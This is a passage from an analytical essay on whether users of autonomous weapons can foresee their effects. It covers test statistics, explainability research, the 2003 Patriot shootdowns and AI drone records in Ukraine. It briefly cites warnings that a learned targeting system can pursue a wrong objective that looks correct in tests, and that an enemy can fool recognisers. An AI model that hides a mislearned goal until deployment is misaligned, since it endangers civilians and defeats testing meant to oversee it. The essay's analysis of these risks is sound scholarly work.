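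A gunner chooses the point around which shells scatter, and so can check on a map what lies within 200 metres of it. An autonomous weapon strikes wherever something matches its target profile, perhaps anywhere along ten kilometres of road. This gives the user more to assess, but the task is of the same kind, because a user who knows the traffic and the error rates can calculate the expected strikes, as the gunner can.

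Another difference is that the gunner directs a shell at a specific military objective, as the law requires, while the munition's user chooses only a category of target. A shell that lands on a bus has therefore missed, but a munition that dives on a bus has hit the target it selected. This difference is real, but the ICRC cannot base its ban on it, because no user of an autonomous weapon picks the specific target and the ICRC would still permit some of these weapons under restrictions. If choosing a suitable category and area can count as directing a weapon, it is hard to see why knowing the likely spread of its strikes should not count as foreseeing its effects.

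Whether a user can foresee a weapon's effects depends largely on the scale of the prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as how far people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, and applies the idea at every scale from a single query to a whole field of technology. A gunner can predict the effects of a barrage, though not of a single shell. Proportionality concerns the harm expected from an attack, so the barrage is usually the right scale for a gunner. The attack as a whole would also be the right scale for many autonomous weapons if their users had equally dependable figures.

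### Wide distributions and unknown ones

The ICRC comes closest to answering the artillery objection when it discusses swarms. It writes that the performance of complex swarms "cannot be absolutely known", so users would have to rely on probability distributions for the conditions they expect. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a system, and concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

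As it stands, this argument proves too little. Nobody knows for certain where a shell will land either, and the ICRC's own standard does not require absolute knowledge. Reliance on a probability distribution shows only that more than one outcome is possible. If the distribution is wide but well established, the commander can see that the swarm might destroy between two and forty vehicles and can decide not to use it near a town.

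The phrase about anticipated conditions supports a better argument. A distribution of effects measured under one set of conditions may be useless under another, and the user may not know which conditions the weapon will encounter. In that case the user does not know the distribution, which is a different problem from knowing that it is wide.

The convoy of 20 relief trucks from the worked example shows the difference. The user should expect 0.2 strikes on it if the weapon's errors are scattered, but 20 if the weapon always mistakes that model of truck for a tank. Let q be the probability that the weapon has this fault:

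expected strikes = 0.2(1 − q) + 20q

The forecast is about 0.4 strikes if q is 1% and about 4.2 if q is 20%. Unless someone has tested the weapon on that model of truck, the user has to guess q, and the forecast varies tenfold depending on the guess. A gunner doesn't have to guess a comparable number, because firing tables are based on measured shots.

Some weapons that use machine learning are open to an objection that does not apply to ordinary artillery. The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a targeting system can learn the wrong objective and still look correct in development, because that objective happens to produce the right behavior in tests. The error appears only in new situations, and making the system more capable may only make it better at finding the wrong targets.

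The ICRC's case is strongest against weapons that keep learning during an attack, because the test results then describe an earlier version of the weapon. Testing may firmly establish the distribution of a frozen model's effects under the test conditions, and a user who stays within those conditions can know roughly what to expect. The ICRC's argument does not show that frozen models are indiscriminate by nature, even when nobody can follow their reasoning.

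The possible outcomes are limited even when their distribution is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues note that a system's hardware and software restrict what it can do. A torpedo with an unreliable recogniser might attack the wrong vessel, but it will not attack a vehicle on land. If the user knows that only warships are within its range, the worst possible outcome may be tolerable even though its probability is unknown.

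This makes it hard to apply the label "indiscriminate by nature" to a whole class of weapons. Whether the label fits depends on which uses count as normal, and a swarm that would be highly unpredictable in a town might have very few possible victims in the deep ocean. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly treats reliability as relative to a task and a particular user, and so as unlikely to support blanket conclusions about a weapon. A state that wanted to sell the ocean swarm as lawful would still have to explain what would stop a buyer from launching it in a harbour.

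## The view that the user must understand the system

The crew of a gun that uses a learned model to recognise missiles may know very well what the gun will hit, even though nobody can say exactly how the model recognises them. Some people still think the crew should not be allowed to rely on the gun, because they believe users must understand their weapons. This requirement can mean two things.

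Functional understanding is knowing what triggers a weapon, where it fails and how often. Inner understanding is knowing how particular sensor readings led to a particular output. A user with functional understanding of the munition in the bus case would know that it dives on any vehicle of a certain size and shape and cannot tell soldiers from commuters. An engineer with inner understanding could say which parts of the image made the munition match this bus to the profile. Wood's dog handler has a lot of functional understanding and almost no inner understanding. The crew of the gun with the learned model could be in the same position, since the earlier table rates their understanding "low" only because they don't know the reasons for the model's outputs.

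### What triggers the weapon and where it fails

Suppose a weapon's test certificate gives a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank. That figure is an average over the test conditions. An officer who plans to use the weapon on a particular road at dusk needs a different figure:

P(mistake | this road, this light, this traffic), not P(mistake)

If the officer knows that the weapon identifies vehicles by their heat and confuses tanks with lorries that have been running all day, they can tell that evening traffic will cause more mistakes than average. With only the certificate, they can't tell whether the weapon will do better or worse than the certified figure. Without functional understanding, then, a user can apply the test results to a planned attack only if the attack closely repeats the tests. This is the best argument for requiring such understanding, and it is hard to rebut.

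Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds. Commanders already allow for wind, distance and visibility. With an AI-enabled weapon, they also have to consider how it will behave when more people and vehicles are around, and how the enemy might try to fool it. To do this, a commander needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation". Kwik and Van Engers do not expect commanders to trace the algorithm's calculations, since nobody could do that in the middle of a battle without an expert at hand. They suggest that knowing how inputs relate to outputs would probably be enough.

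Their example of what happens without this knowledge is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. A main cause was that nobody had paid enough attention during design to finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them and could not act to prevent the incident.

Campaigners for a treaty also ask that users have a functional understanding of the system. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the governmental experts in Geneva on 4 March, Stop Killer Robots called this understanding "a key component of meaningful human control". The campaign welcomed a paragraph in the draft text on measures that would contribute to it. The statement does not specify how much a user has to know.

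Functional understanding differs from predictability, because a user can have either without the other. A crew told that their gun has fired only at missiles in 500 engagements at sea can predict what it will do in the next one without knowing what triggers it. They lose that ability when the ship enters a harbour, whereas a crew who know the triggers can work out what the gun might do there. The bus case showed that a user can also understand a system without being able to foresee what it will do.

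It is less clear who has to understand the system. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, writes that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits stated in the weapon review and the instructions for use. Kwik and Van Engers also favour simple, concrete rules that a commander can follow without going into detail. An instruction like "do not use where lorries have been running all day" would give the officer on the road much of what they need. But the people who write instructions cannot list every situation, and a user who doesn't know the reason for a rule may not notice a case it should have covered. Instructions can reduce what a user has to know about the weapon, but they probably can't eliminate the need for that knowledge.

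### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Boothby asks, but does not answer, whether good test results are enough if a system might be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. CNAS also warned of this danger.

Suppose developers train a tank recogniser on pictures in which every tank is under camouflage netting, and the recogniser learns to look for netting. Testers then show it 3,000 civilian vehicles, and it mistakes none of them for tanks. If p is the true rate of mistakes, the chance of it making none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a statistician would conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

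Suppose that one in 10,000 civilian vehicles in the test region carries netting. The chance that none of the 3,000 did is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the clean record is unsurprising. If the army then fights where a tenth of civilian trucks carry netting for shade, the weapon will strike that tenth, a hundred times the statistician's limit. The statistician calculated the limit correctly, but it applies only to traffic like that in the tests.

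An engineer who could see that the recogniser relied on netting would have found the problem before the recogniser made a mistake. Kwik and Van Engers compare this to an exam in which students must show their working so that the examiner can tell whether they understand the subject. Testers could also have found the problem by showing the recogniser the same trucks with and without netting, so defenders of inner understanding go too far when they claim, as they often do, that only reasons can reveal this kind of fault. But the testers would first have had to suspect the netting, and knowing the recogniser's reasons is a good way to find out what to suspect.

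In this example, the engineer needs the inner understanding. Once the engineer has found the fault, the officer who activates the weapon needs only functional understanding, which here means knowing that it fires at anything under netting. Kwik and Van Engers accept this division. They want developers to make systems interpretable during design and testing and to tell users about the weaknesses they find, and they think it would probably be unreasonable to demand interpretation at the moment of use.

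Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the commander has to know the basis of a system's output. He compares this to the reasons that police officers must give for an arrest and judges must give for a ruling. A commander, he argues, can hardly verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the system weighed that information. He also worries that, when judging proportionality, a commander might rely on a system's weighing of civilian harm against military advantage without knowing how the system did it.

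This argument works best for software that recommends targets to a person. Someone who can reject a recommendation needs some basis for doing so, and the fact that the computer found a match is a weak one. But the user of an unsupervised autonomous weapon doesn't see the match before the strike, so an explanation of it would come too late to help verify the target. And if the ICRC is right that people must judge proportionality themselves, nobody should rely on a machine's assessment of it.

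Sullivan's description of neural networks also implies that his demand is very hard to meet. A single prediction can involve millions of operations, and he thinks people could not make sense of them even if they traced them all. If he is right, requiring commanders to have inner understanding would amount to banning neural networks from targeting. Some people would welcome such a ban, but they should argue for it directly.

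### Finding out what went wrong

Understanding how a system works internally may matter more after a strike than before it. Boothby accepts that human decision-makers also make mistakes, and that the pace of modern war probably makes mistakes more likely. But he suggests that people can identify, understand, forgive and learn from a human's error, whereas with AI they may be unable to discover what went wrong in time, or at all.

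States have a legal duty to stop violations of IHL and prevent them from happening again. Kwik and Van Engers argue that this duty requires states to find out why a weapon struck the wrong target and either correct the fault or withdraw the weapon. If a hundred other munitions run the same software, all of them need the correction. If the enemy caused the error with a trick, commanders elsewhere need to know. An opaque system makes all this harder, especially if the weapon destroyed itself on impact.

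Investigators can still learn a good deal without understanding the model's internal calculations, as long as the armed force has kept a copy of the frozen model and the sensor data from the strike. They can run the model on the same images again, digitally remove the netting from a truck, and see whether the model still classifies it as a tank. If it doesn't, the netting led the model to classify the truck as a tank. This method works less well when several programs interact. For example, a weapon may strike the wrong building because its navigation software took it to the wrong street. As Kwik and Van Engers point out, a system can be opaque as a whole even if people can interpret each model in it. If the weapon kept learning in flight, investigators may also have no copy of the version that fired.

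Kwik and Van Engers warn that a system's opacity could protect its users and designers by keeping them ignorant. In *US v. Coscia*, a 2017 American case, a court held that a trader had intended to manipulate the market with a high-speed trading program, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked the programmers for the function that did so. Kwik and Van Engers report the worry that he might not have been convicted if he had asked only for profit and the method had emerged from the program without anyone requesting it. The Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch research institute for international law, makes the same point about weapons in its summary of their later work. It says that an error in an unexplainable system might count as unforeseeable, which would make it difficult to hold anyone accountable. This is a good reason to want someone to understand the weapon, but it does not show that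 the person must be its user.

### A minimum of each

In that later work, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), Kwik and Van Engers address the problem that making a system easier to explain may make it perform worse. They argue that IHL sets a minimum for performance and a minimum for explainability. Once a system meets both, performance takes priority. If P stands for performance and X for explainability, the rule is:

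choose the system with the highest P, among those with P ≥ P_min and X ≥ X_min

The table applies it to four imaginary recognisers that detect tanks equally well. P is the percentage of civilian vehicles that each recogniser does not mistake for tanks, and X is a score out of ten. The minimums are 90% for P and 4 for X.

| Recogniser | P | X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network with no explanations | 99% | 1 | Too opaque |
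| Network whose main features engineers can inspect | 96% | 5 | Chosen |
| Simpler model with readable weights | 93% | 8 | Acceptable, but performs worse |
| Short list of written rules | 85% | 10 | Performs too badly |

On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the chosen recogniser would lead to 40 mistaken strikes and the opaque one to 10. If the test figures are right, the minimum for explainability would therefore result in strikes on 30 more vehicles and whoever is in them. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledged in their earlier article that accepting lower performance may seem counterintuitive when better performance could save more lives. Their best defence is probably that the 99% figure is less trustworthy than the 96%, since the opaque recogniser could have an undetected fault like the one with the netting. This defence values explainability as evidence about performance, so it would be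 much weaker if testers found another way to rule out such faults.

The trade-off may not always arise, because opaque models do not always perform better. When it does, most of the disagreement is about the value of X_min. Setting it at zero means accepting tested reliability as enough, while setting it at ten would require written rules for everything.

### From "cannot explain" to "blind firing"

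The ICRC compares using a weapon to firing blind if the weapon's design prevents the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. The ICRC adds that opacity may cause this problem during the weapon's legal review, its use, or both.

This argument claims first that a user who cannot explain the output cannot predict it, and second that a user who cannot predict it cannot direct the weapon. The second claim is plausible if "predict" allows for probabilities, as it must for artillery. The first is false for a crew in open sea who know well how their gun has performed, because they can predict its output even if they cannot explain how its frozen model recognises missiles.

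Firing is blind when the user does not know who they might hit, even if they fully understand the weapon. A soldier who holds a rifle around a corner and pulls the trigger may know exactly how the rifle works but not who is there. Someone who lays an anti-personnel mine on a shared path likewise does not know who will step on it. A user who does not understand how a weapon works is therefore not necessarily firing blindly.

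The ICRC could reply that the crew only think they know the gun's effects. The statistician in the netting example also had an excellent record to rely on. This is the best defence of the argument, but it leads to a different conclusion. Opacity makes it harder to tell whether a good record will hold in new conditions, so the user of an opaque weapon needs more evidence, or surroundings in which a hidden fault could do little harm. The crew at sea may have both, but an officer using the netting recogniser on a village road has neither.

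The ICRC's wording partly allows for this, since the ICRC writes that opacity "may" prevent the user from predicting the output. On that reading, the argument applies only to weapons whose opacity prevents the user from foreseeing their effects. The requirement of predictability already covers those weapons, so the argument adds only a warning that opaque weapons may be unpredictable.

Kwik and Van Engers draw a more cautious conclusion than the ICRC. They find no explicit ban on opaque AI in IHL, but think one could argue that no state can use *fully* opaque AI and still meet all its obligations. They note that opacity comes in degrees, from systems that reveal nothing to those that allow a rough ranking of the factors that mattered. Their argument is persuasive for a weapon whose behaviour neither its makers nor its users understand. It applies less clearly to the gun at sea, because the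 crew have the "reasonable understanding" that Kwik and Van Engers ask of a commander. Boothby expects states fighting for survival to pursue such weapons vigorously, even if some readings of the law would prohibit them.

### Whether explanations help people predict

If inner understanding automatically gave people functional understanding, there would be less reason to separate the two. Researchers have tested something close to this by showing people how a model works and asking them to predict what it will do. None of the experiments below involved weapons, and most participants were members of the public or students.

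*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments, four with 3,800 participants in total. Participants used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see how the model weighted the facts, while the other half saw only its predictions. The models gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

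In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw the workings of the eight-fact model were the worst, behind even those who saw no workings. Seeing the workings thus helped when the model was simple enough for people to do the sums themselves, but a neural network that classifies images is far more complex than that.

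The researchers also included an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued far too highly. People who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, had the same result. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from it. Predicting a model and noticing when it is wrong are therefore separate abilities, and improving one can harm the other. For someone supervising a weapon, a plain warning that a target looks unusual might be more useful than a display of how the software reached its match.

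Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of neural networks, which are closer to what a weapon might use. They recruited 32 students with some training in computing or statistics and collected 2,166 responses in 39 test sessions. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted a network's answers before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. In the tests on new cases, half of the networks' answers were wrong, so students could not predict them reliably just by working out the right answer.

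Without explanations, the students predicted about 63% of answers correctly for the reviews and 71% for incomes. Only two of the 20 comparisons showed a clear improvement. One kind of explanation raised accuracy on incomes by 11.25 percentage points, and another raised it by 9.53 points when students had to predict how the network would respond to an altered case. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so even these gains call for some caution. The margins of error were also wide, so the other explanations may have helped a little.

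The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. An armed force that asks its operators whether they understand a weapon might therefore learn very little about whether they can predict its behaviour.

More recent work suggests that the best explanation depends on the model and on what people need to do with it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) collected 27,600 responses from 340 people who tried to predict how an AI model would classify wines or mushrooms. Explanations that listed each factor's weight helped most with the wines, where the factors mostly had proportional effects, while if-then rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular.

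Two of their other findings bear more directly on weapons. People were worse at changing a factor to get a different answer from the model than at predicting its answer. Users of weapons often face the harder task, for example when deciding how a relief convoy could mark its trucks so that the weapon will not identify them as targets. People were also less accurate when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them. An officer who learned a weapon's rules on a course six months ago may no longer understand it well enough to use it, so a card listing the weapon's known failures might help more than another lecture on how it works.

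Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which might seem easier to use than weights or rules. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer a follow-up question, first without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer and then after seeing it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but acknowledge that the sample was too small to measure small effects well.

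The gap between confidence and accuracy outweighs the small gain in accuracy. If those ratings corresponded to forecasts of 65% before the explanation and 85% after it, the Brier score, where lower is better, would rise from 0.24 to 0.28. People would have become worse forecasters even though they got slightly more answers right. Some participants switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers dangerous.

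Some researchers now use AI models in place of human participants. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports tests with five such stand-ins of differing strength. The researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped the weak stand-ins predict that behaviour but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. This is weak evidence about people, since *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI stand-ins can bypass the explanation, and in Hong and Roth's study an AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time.

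Experiments with images are closer to target recognition. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one in which people studied five examples of an image classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new images. Some saw heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of what the classifier had used. They predicted its decisions less well than people who saw no explanation. An operator with a misleading display could likewise be worse off than one with no display.

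*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) instead measured how well people performed a task with an image model's help. Experts who saw heatmaps in addition to other explanations were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those who did not, but there were too few experts to rule out chance. Lay users seemed to trust an inaccurate model too much, and their results improved most when the model was more accurate.

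## Whether test results hold in combat

An officer who doesn't know how a weapon recognises its targets has to rely on its record, which comes mostly from test ranges. People who think tested reliability is enough expect the weapon to do about as well in combat, while those who insist on foreseeable effects doubt that it will, or at least doubt that the officer can know whether it will. Most of their other disagreements concern law or ethics, but evidence can help settle this one.

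### What a clean record supports

The statistician's calculation in the netting example follows a general rule. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes n trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thus 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the weapon fails less than 1% of the time. A claim of less than 0.01% would require 30,000 such trials, which few armed forces could afford with an expensive missile. If the weapon fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the 1% claim requires about 470 trials.

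The trials also have to be independent. A recognition system that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same image, so 300 passes over one tank in the same light provide little more evidence than one pass.

The rule holds however many situations a weapon might encounter, provided that the trials are a random sample of them. If testers could draw 300 situations at random from the coming battle and the weapon failed in none of them, the result would support a failure rate below 1% for that battle. But nobody can sample a battle that hasn't happened yet, so the 1% applies only to the conditions on the test range. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) includes this restriction in its definition of accuracy, which is the probability of an acceptable output for an input "sampled from a given distribution".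 It treats robustness separately, as whether performance declines gracefully near or slightly beyond the edge of the conditions that the designers had in mind.

### When the conditions change

Suppose a recogniser classifies 99% of vehicles correctly in open ground and 79% in clutter, such as rubble, hedges and parked cars. Its overall accuracy depends on where the vehicles are:

accuracy = 0.99 × (share in the open) + 0.79 × (share in clutter)

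| Share in the open | Share in clutter | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the test set) | 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% | 79% |

If an army tested the recogniser on the mixture in the first row and then fought in the conditions of the third, the error rate would rise from 5% to 17%, even though the recogniser had not changed.

If the testers report the two rates separately, a user who knows the terrain can calculate the 83% before the attack. This kind of change makes the weapon less accurate without making it unpredictable. However, the separate rates are less precise than the overall one. In a test of 300 vehicles with four-fifths in the open, only 60 would be in clutter, and the margin of error on the 79% would be about ten percentage points either way.

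An untested condition causes more trouble. Suppose 30% of the vehicles in the battle are standing in snow, which the test set did not include, and the rest appear in the same mixture as in the tests. The recogniser will correctly identify 95% of the other 70%, but its accuracy in snow could be anything from 0% to 100%. Overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 66.5% and 96.5%, and more trials without snow would not narrow the range.

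### Why an enemy makes it worse

Unlike the weather or the seasons, an enemy looks for a weapon's weaknesses. Suppose an army can hide its tanks in ten ways, of which nine never fool a weapon's target recogniser and the tenth fools it half the time. In a test that uses all ten equally often, the recogniser will detect 95% of tanks. Once the enemy discovers which method works, it will use only that one, and the detection rate will fall to 50%. The average across test conditions matters when conditions vary by chance, but against an enemy who learns, the worst condition matters more, and it may be one the enemy invents after the tests.

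A trick that fools one copy of the software will also fool every other copy, so the failures happen together rather than scattered across the fleet. The 3/n rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that failures are independent.

When a recogniser misses hidden tanks, this is mainly a problem for the army using it, but it can also put civilians at risk if the army responds by setting the recogniser to accept weaker matches. The recogniser will then find more of the hidden tanks, but it will probably also mistake more civilian trucks for tanks. A user who relies on the original test figures would underestimate how often it makes that mistake.

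### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system worked well against ballistic missiles, its main targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the system also shot down the two friendly aircraft mentioned earlier, killing three people.

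One was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet had just begun to descend, and its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because a power supply had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

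The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have. The British board of inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, since the jet's flight path was changing. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had a poor view of the wider airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The American investigation found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports its conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

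Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before the system could fire. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed on 2 April. By his account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down.

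The official account is less detailed and places more blame on the soldiers. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but their published summary did not explain why. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

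In both cases, the people in charge could not foresee what they were about to hit, but different properties failed. The software that classified the Tornado seems to have applied its criteria as programmed, so the fault was in the specification, which a reliability figure does not cover. The false missile track was a failure of reliability. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready also lacked functional understanding, because he either did not know or did not remember that the order would make an automatic battery fire.

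A change in conditions lay behind both shootdowns. The designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, in which largely automatic operation makes sense. In Iraq, nine missiles arrived among about 41,000 friendly flights, and the Defense Science Board called the system's software and procedures "a poor match to the conditions". The system shot down about 1 in 20,000 friendly flights, but by Hawley's count those two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements. As on the busy road in the worked example, a low error rate produced a large share of wrong targets because real targets were so rare.

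The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one per million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. Tests could hardly have ruled out a rate that low, because testers would need about three million error-free observations to show that the true rate was lower.

Defenders of testing can fairly say that there was warning of the Patriot's failures, although it is often used as an example of a system that tests failed to prepare anyone for. Its system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises, so those failures were technically predictable and commanders could have planned for them. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he writes that later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident.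 A member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". If so, the Army had evidence of the danger before the war and did not act on it.

The Patriot case is a stronger argument for testing than for relying on a success rate. The useful evidence was in the details of particular failures, which an officer who saw only the system's record against missiles would have missed. People wrote the Patriot's rules, so systems that don't use learned models can also fail when conditions change.

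### What American testers expect

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) advises the people who must produce the evidence that policies such as Directive 3000.09 require. It openly acknowledges the limits of testing, and the problems it lists include opaque components that lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

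Testers of older weapons can often use physics to fill the gaps between their tests. If they fire a shell at 20 and 40 degrees, they can calculate fairly well what it will do at 30. They may have no such model for a learned component, so success in light and heavy rain does not guarantee success in moderate rain. The guidebook gives an example similar to the recogniser that looked for netting. A vehicle may have learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, in which case it would pass every test with a real stop sign.

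Combat situations vary in temperature, visibility, sun angle, vegetation, bystanders, other vehicles and the enemy's behaviour, and the Department of Defense estimates that the combinations could easily number "billions to trillions". Training data is finite, and realistic data about a foreign enemy in combat is particularly hard to obtain.

People also find new uses for weapons. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to destroy stationary targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The crews could judge for themselves whether the new technique worked. With an autonomous weapon, testers would have to do most of that evaluation before anyone relied on the new use.

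Whether test results hold in combat affects who can be held responsible for a strike. The guidebook states that when a machine acts independently, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. An officer who relies on their test results is relying on their guesses about a battle they will not see.

Testing can create some of the gap between test results and combat performance. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting the model until it does well there, they may unintentionally make it worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical scenes. Its European score would rise, and nobody would notice the loss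 until somebody used the weapon elsewhere. This effect is plausible and familiar from other uses of machine learning, but the paper does not measure its size in weapons.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers some measured rates. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported in October that both sides now use drones with AI. In most of these drones, software performs only part of the attack. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, describes Ukrainian drones that use machine vision for the last several hundred metres, which can still hit their targets if jamming cuts the pilot's link. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Their record is therefore better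 evidence about whether software can follow a target in combat than about whether it can choose one.

The HX-2, a loitering munition made by the German company Helsing, reportedly hit its target in all 17 launches of a German trial in October 2025, according to Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. With so few launches, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 16%. At the front, it reached its target on only 5 of 14 missions (36%), according to internal German defence ministry information reported in Politico's *Germany is betting big on killer drones* (2026).

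Helsing replied that the front-line sample was too small for reliable conclusions. It is too small to give an exact hit rate, since 5 hits in 14 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%, but it is large enough to show that the rate was lower than in the German trial. If the true rate at the front had been 84%, the lowest that the German trial supports, the chance of 5 or fewer hits would have been about 1 in 16,000. The weapon, the conditions or both must have differed between the trial and the front.

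Learned recognition may have had little to do with the drone's poor performance. According to the ministry's information, most of the losses came from technical problems, including unstable video and limits in acquiring targets, rather than from Russian countermeasures. The drone also had a fixed camera without zoom, according to Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*, so operators had to fly it dangerously close to identify anything. In other front-line tests, only a quarter of the drones launched. People familiar with those tests blamed the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. More importantly, the Kyiv Post reported that, according to a German ministry presentation, the drones lacked the components they needed for all three of their planned AI functions, including terminal guidance and visual target acquisition.

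The 36% figure is thus good evidence that a whole weapon can do far worse at the front than on a range, but it is poor evidence about AI and does not prove that learned recognition fails in combat. Defence officials said the figures came from an earlier configuration, so the drones that flew in Ukraine may not have been the same as those that flew in Germany. A test certificate may therefore not apply to the version used in combat.

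By mid-2026 the HX-2 was doing better. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew whose drone could pick out targets by itself and, once the pilot confirmed one, finish the attack alone. It still could not tell whether a target was already destroyed. On the day of DW's visit, the motor at first failed to start, and the crew later gave up because of cloud. On their next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. In an American exercise in Lithuania, 15 of 17 HX-2s hit their targets and the other two narrowly missed, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers in a Ukrainian film put the success rate in combat at about 80%, but this was their impression, not a count.

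AI guidance is meanwhile in routine use on a much larger scale. Janes (2026) reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. It is unclear how the channel arrived at this figure, though it had no obvious reason to overstate the success of a Ukrainian weapon.

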